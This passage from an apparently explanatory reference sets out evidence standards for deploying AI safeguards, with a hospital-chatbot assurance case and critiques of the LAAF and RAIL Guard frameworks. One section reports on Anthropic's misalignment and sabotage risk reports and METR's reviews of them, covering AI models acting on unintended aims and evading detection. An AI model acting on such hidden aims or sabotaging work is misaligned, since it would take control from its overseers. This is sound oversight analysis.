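None of these methods can show that a framework prevents rare disasters. By the rule of three, showing that it lets through fewer than one catastrophic error in 100,000 cases takes about 300,000 independent cases with no such error. Organisations can instead stage drills with planted errors and examine near misses. Drills can show that staff are able to catch a particular kind of error when they half expect one, but not how often that error will occur or whether anyone will be paying attention when it does.

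## Setting the evidence required before high-stakes use

Even a good field study leaves some doubt, so anyone who adopts a framework has to decide how much evidence is enough. That depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A hospital that discusses a framework at a staff meeting risks wasting an hour of its employees' time, but if it uses the framework to decide which patients' messages a nurse will read, it could miss a heart attack.

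### A graded standard

The standard in the table below is this reference's proposal, and no regulator, journal or professional body has adopted it. Each use also requires the evidence in the rows above it.

| Use | What it covers | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion | Teaching, planning or drafting a policy | A clear description, claims with their limits, and correct facts about the law and earlier research |
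| Internal trial | Staff run the framework on past cases or beside normal work, and nobody acts on its output without the usual checks | A version that others can run, a test against a simple baseline with counts, and a list of known failures |
| Low-stakes use | Mistakes are cheap and easy to undo, as when a chatbot gives a library's opening hours | The same comparison on the adopter's own model, a sample of scores that people have checked, a short supervised pilot, and a way for users to complain |
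| High-stakes use | Mistakes can seriously harm people's health, liberty, livelihood or safety | The eight items in the next table |

The same software can need very different evidence depending on where it is used, and its use can change without anyone deciding to change it. If people start asking a library's chatbot whether they qualify for housing benefit, the library has moved into high-stakes use. It should then block those questions or find the evidence that high-stakes use requires.

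| Required for high-stakes use | Reason | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A list of claims, with the evidence for each | The adopter can see which claims it is relying on | The adopter can write the list itself |
| A strong simple baseline | A paragraph of instructions might do the same job for almost nothing | Disqualifying |
| Results for each component, or a statement that researchers tested only the bundle | Someone will eventually want to drop a part to save money | The adopter can use the whole bundle unchanged |
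| A validated score | A higher score may only mean that the answers suit the judge | Disqualifying if the main result depends on the score |
| Raw counts with intervals | The adopter has to plan for the unfavourable end of the range | Disqualifying if nobody can recover the counts |
| A rerun by outsiders | Authors easily overlook bugs in their own work | Disqualifying, but a confidential rerun is enough |
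| Field evidence from a matching setting | Workload, staff and users all affect the result | Disqualifying |
| Monitoring, with a rule for withdrawal | Models and working habits change after a study ends | Disqualifying |

A framework that meets seven of these eight items could still be useless if the missing one is a validated score, because the baseline, the intervals and the rerun would all concern a number that means little. Olteanu and colleagues similarly observe that poor choices early in a study make it hard to choose well later.

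Even with all eight items, an adopter should reject a framework if the unfavourable end of an interval is worse than it can accept, if the developers tuned the system on the test cases, or if the system passes mainly by giving answers too vague to use. The adopter should write down its limits before seeing any results, so that the results don't influence them.

A matching setting has similar users, decisions, language and workload. The trials of AI Consult in Nairobi would be decent evidence for a chain of clinics in Kampala with similarly trained staff, but much weaker evidence for a German hospital staffed by specialists.

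The standard restricts only routine use. A hospital can still go first, without waiting for field evidence from another, by running a study with ethical approval, a comparison group and someone who has the authority to stop it.

### Assurance cases

Eight kinds of evidence are hard to weigh without a clear statement of what they are meant to prove. An assurance case provides one. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers have long written such cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. They start with one main claim, divide it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and attach evidence to each. A good case also lists its assumptions and the best reasons to think it is wrong.

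Writing an assurance case doesn't make a system safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to answer questions about preparing for day surgery, such as when to stop eating and which tablets to take. Software checks each answer and rewrites the poor ones, and a nurse takes over when a message sounds urgent. The main claim might be that, for adults booked for day surgery, with this version of the model and a nurse on duty, the chatbot does no more harm than the telephone line it replaces. A short case could look like this:

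| Smaller claim | Evidence the hospital needs | What a framework paper can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| We know how the chatbot could hurt someone | A list of hazards from nurses, anaesthetists and patients, checked against past incidents | Ideas for the list |
| Its advice matches our guidelines | Pharmacists' blind ratings of several hundred answers | Nothing, because the guidelines and answers are local |
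| Rewriting makes the answers safer | A comparison with the same model given better instructions | A method to try and a rough idea of the size of the effect |
| Urgent messages reach a nurse in time | Test messages, a silent run and a pilot at peak hours | A design for the handover |
| We will notice if it gets worse, and switch it off | A monitoring plan, a named person and a rehearsal of the switch-off | A list of roles and records |

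All five claims have to hold. Excellent advice about fasting doesn't help a patient with chest pain whose message never reaches a nurse.

The claim about urgent messages shows how a hospital can work out how much testing it needs. Suppose it expects 100,000 messages a year, and 1% of them are urgent. If the software misses 2% of those, 20 patients a year will get an automatic reply when they needed a nurse. By the rule of three, testing 150 realistic urgent messages without a miss would rule out only miss rates above 2%. To rule out more than two missed patients a year, the hospital would need to test 1,500 without a miss.

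LAAF could help the hospital write this case, because it specifies who should decide what and which records to keep. It requires a recorded justification for the cut-off below which the software flags an answer as poorly supported. In an example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, clinical guidelines support three of an answer's four statements. The answer scores 0.75, so with a cut-off of 0.85 the software sends it for review. But by the same arithmetic, an answer with 19 supported statements and one dangerous fabricated statement would score 0.95 and pass. Chaturvedi and colleagues sensibly advise each organisation to set the cut-off using its own labelled examples. The hospital can therefore cite their paper to support a claim that somebody is responsible for the cut-off, but not that the cut-off protects patients.

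RAIL Guard's experiments could justify trying the rewriting step, but the hospital would need to watch for vague answers, which can be unsafe in this setting. A patient told only to "ask your surgical team about your medicines" might be unable to reach the team that evening, keep taking a blood thinner, and bleed heavily during the operation. Yet the answer sounds responsible, and an LLM judge would probably score it highly.

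### An outside review that accepted the conclusion but not the evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains an argument of this kind about misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. It has eight main claims, several with sub-claims, and a section on limitations. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Its four sub-claims use weaker terms, "unlikely" in two and "somewhat unlikely" in the other two. Four moderate reasons can together support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't all fail in the same circumstances, and layered safeguards often do fail together.

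METR, an organisation that evaluates risks from AI, assessed this part of the report in its October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

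A reader can accept a conclusion and still reject the argument for it. A hospital's chatbot could go six months without an incident because hardly anyone asks it about medicines. Its managers would be right that it had done no harm, but they would have learned almost nothing about whether its filter worked. That gap in their knowledge would matter as soon as more patients asked about medicines.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier Anthropic report. It agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but called the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". It agreed partly because of later evidence, including its own tests and a lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR also drew some confidence from weeks of public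 use without major incidents. That is reasonable evidence if somebody would have noticed an incident, but a hospital can't assume that anyone would notice when a patient reads a wrong answer at home.

Outside review has limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. A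 hospital that commissions a review should give the reviewer at least that right and preferably hold no veto over publication.

### Verdicts on LAAF and RAIL Guard

Readers can use LAAF for discussion and design once they correct the date it gives for the EU's high-risk rules. A hospital could use it to find out that nobody has the authority to overrule its chatbot, or that its contract doesn't require the supplier to announce updates. LAAF is not yet ready for an internal trial because it has no working version. The hospital could build one, but the results would be evidence for the hospital's version.

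RAIL Guard supports an internal trial. It has software to run, a comparison with retrying, and an honest account of several failures. An organisation could move on to low-stakes use after checking a sample of the scores and running a pilot, but the distance to high-stakes use is much greater:

| Required for high-stakes use | RAIL Guard |
|---|---|
| List of claims | Mostly clear, though "zero impact" on completed tasks is too strong |
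| Strong simple baseline | Partly: retrying, but no arm with better instructions |
| Component results | Partly: four of the seven sensible combinations of agent checks |
| Validated score | No for text, though people labelled the agent scenarios |
| Counts with intervals | Readers can recover most counts and must calculate the intervals |
| Rerun by outsiders | None reported |
| Field evidence | None |
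| Monitoring and withdrawal | The software keeps a history of its rewrites, but the paper has no rule for withdrawal |

Verma and colleagues nevertheless recommend server rewriting, their most aggressive method, for high-stakes domains. Their evidence in healthcare is 27 outputs that fell below the pass mark. Server rewriting brought all 27 above it, compared with 16 for self-repair and 13 for retrying. The failure rates for each model imply that 19 of the 27 outputs came from GPT-5.2 and only eight from the other three models combined. Even if the judge were perfect, 27 successes out of 27 would be consistent with server rewriting failing about one time in ten.

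The recommendation also comes with the 22.3% loss of usefulness, measured across all domains. One can defend it by arguing that a cautious answer is better than a harmful one, but that argument is weak if the patient acts on an unhelpful answer instead of going to a nurse. Verma and colleagues did not test what people do next. They recommend human involvement for high-risk tools in system administration, but don't mention it in their advice for high-stakes domains generally.

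Olteanu and colleagues distinguish clear reporting of findings from drawing inferences the findings support. Verma and colleagues report fairly well, since the 27 failures and the lost usefulness are easy to find in their paper, but their inference is weaker. A recommendation that fits their evidence would be to try self-repair on past cases first and have clinicians compare the answers.

### What law and official commitments require

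An adopter might hope that regulators have already settled how much evidence is enough. They have so far settled only part of it:

| Source | Requirement | Date | Does it concern whether safeguards work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems must test and document them, keep logs, allow for human oversight and monitor the systems in use | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | Yes, but providers have a lot of freedom in choosing measures and thresholds |
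| White House accord | Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside safety auditors | End of December 2026 | Possibly, depending on what the auditors examine |
| Illinois law SB 315 | Large developers of frontier AI must have yearly independent audits | From 2028 | Possibly, for the same reason |

The EU's rules come closest to the graded standard. The high-risk uses listed in the European Commission's *AI Act* include hiring, lending, exam scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Providers must test such systems before release, against measures and thresholds that they set in advance and that suit the intended purpose. Their technical documentation must include the test procedures and signed test reports. For most uses outside regulated products, including recruitment software, providers assess their own compliance, so the Act doesn't generally require outsiders to rerun the tests. It also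 doesn't require a comparison with a simpler safeguard.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the details. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. The published standard covers quality management, which concerns how a company organises its work, so a company could follow it carefully and still sell a filter that misses emergencies.

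Chaturvedi and colleagues found in their review that the law is most specific about human oversight and monitoring after release, the areas where they found the least evidence about what works. A hospital may therefore have a clear duty to arrange human oversight but very little research on how to do it.

In the United States, the commitments concern the companies that build the most powerful models, not the hospitals and banks that use them. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire auditors by the end of December, before the January dates for board reviews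 and for the control standards that the auditors might be expected to apply.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement from a US state. If auditors only confirm that a developer followed its own safety plan, the public still won't know whether the plan works.

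Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can form their own view and see which investigators are competent. Auditors face the same difficulty with framework papers. They can confirm that a bank has a filter, a reviewer and a log, but no one can audit the claim that its AI is "responsible" until somebody specifies what would count against it.

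### Cost, rare harms and changing models

Meeting the standard would be expensive, especially for small organisations, but some items take less work than they seem to. If two pharmacists each rate 600 chatbot answers, at three minutes an answer, they need 60 hours in total. Ten hospitals could write 150 urgent test messages each and share the full 1,500. Field studies cost far more, and it seems fair for suppliers to pay for them, provided that outsiders control the analysis. A clinic that still can't afford the evidence could limit its chatbot to low-stakes questions, such as those about parking, and leave questions about medicines to staff.

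Some harms are too rare for any trial to detect, but an organisation can guard against them by limiting what the system can do. If the chatbot has no access to the prescribing software, it can't change a prescription, and an engineer can confirm this by checking its permissions. METR reasoned similarly about limited capabilities. This argument no longer holds once somebody gives the system new powers, so under the withdrawal rule, that should be a reason to stop and reassess.

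A model may also be obsolete before a trial of it ends. The Swedish mammography trial took nearly five years to report its main result, and many language models are replaced within months. But much of the evidence in an assurance case doesn't depend on the model. The list of hazards, the nurses' response times and the rehearsal of the switch-off will usually still apply after an update. For the rest, the hospital can repeat the replay and the silent run before each change.

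American regulators already use a version of this idea for medical software. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe the Food and Drug Administration's predetermined change-control plans, in which a manufacturer states in advance which changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make small updates without a new review each time. A change outside the plan, such as letting the chatbot give advice about children, would need new evidence.

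### Whether to wait for evidence

The most serious objection is that people may come to harm while everyone waits for proof. Suppose a chatbot is already running without a safeguard and causes ten serious errors a month. The hospital thinks there is a 60% chance that a new framework would prevent five of them, and a 40% chance that it would add two by making answers vague. The expected change is:

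*0.6 × (−5) + 0.4 × (+2) = −2.2 errors a month*

Waiting six months for better evidence would therefore allow about 13 more serious errors. If the only choices are to wait or to install the framework now and test it while it runs, on these figures the hospital should install it now. But if nurses on the telephone would make three serious errors a month, switching off the chatbot would prevent seven a month, compared with the framework's expected 2.2. Urgency is a strong argument for installing the framework when the unprotected system has to keep running, as it might if there are no nurses to answer the telephone, but a weak one for launching a new system with an untested safeguard.

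Governments face the same choice when they decide whether to regulate. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that very high standards of evidence can lead governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. They propose that early regulation should aim to produce evidence, and they list 15 goals, including model registration, independent risk assessments and incident reports.

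Bommasani and colleagues (2025) defend the evidence-based approach in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. They argue that scientific understanding should inform policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. They favour incentives for testing before release, more disclosure of companies' safety practices, monitoring for harm afterwards, and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

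The practical proposals overlap a good deal. They disagree mainly over what a government should do while the evidence is thin, and it matters who has to supply the proof. If regulators must prove harm before they can act, companies benefit from a lack of evidence, as Casper and colleagues fear. A company that must instead show its system is acceptable before using it on patients or borrowers loses money while evidence is lacking, so it has a reason to pay for studies. The graded standard puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy the system.

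Some safeguards should need more evidence than others before a regulator requires them. A rule that hospitals must log chatbot conversations is cheap, easy to reverse and likely to produce evidence, so it needs little proof in advance, as long as the logs protect patients' privacy. A rule that every hospital must install a particular rewriting system could make millions of answers worse, so it needs much stronger evidence. For safeguards between these extremes, a regulator could impose the rule for two years and let it lapse unless studies show by then that the safeguard works.
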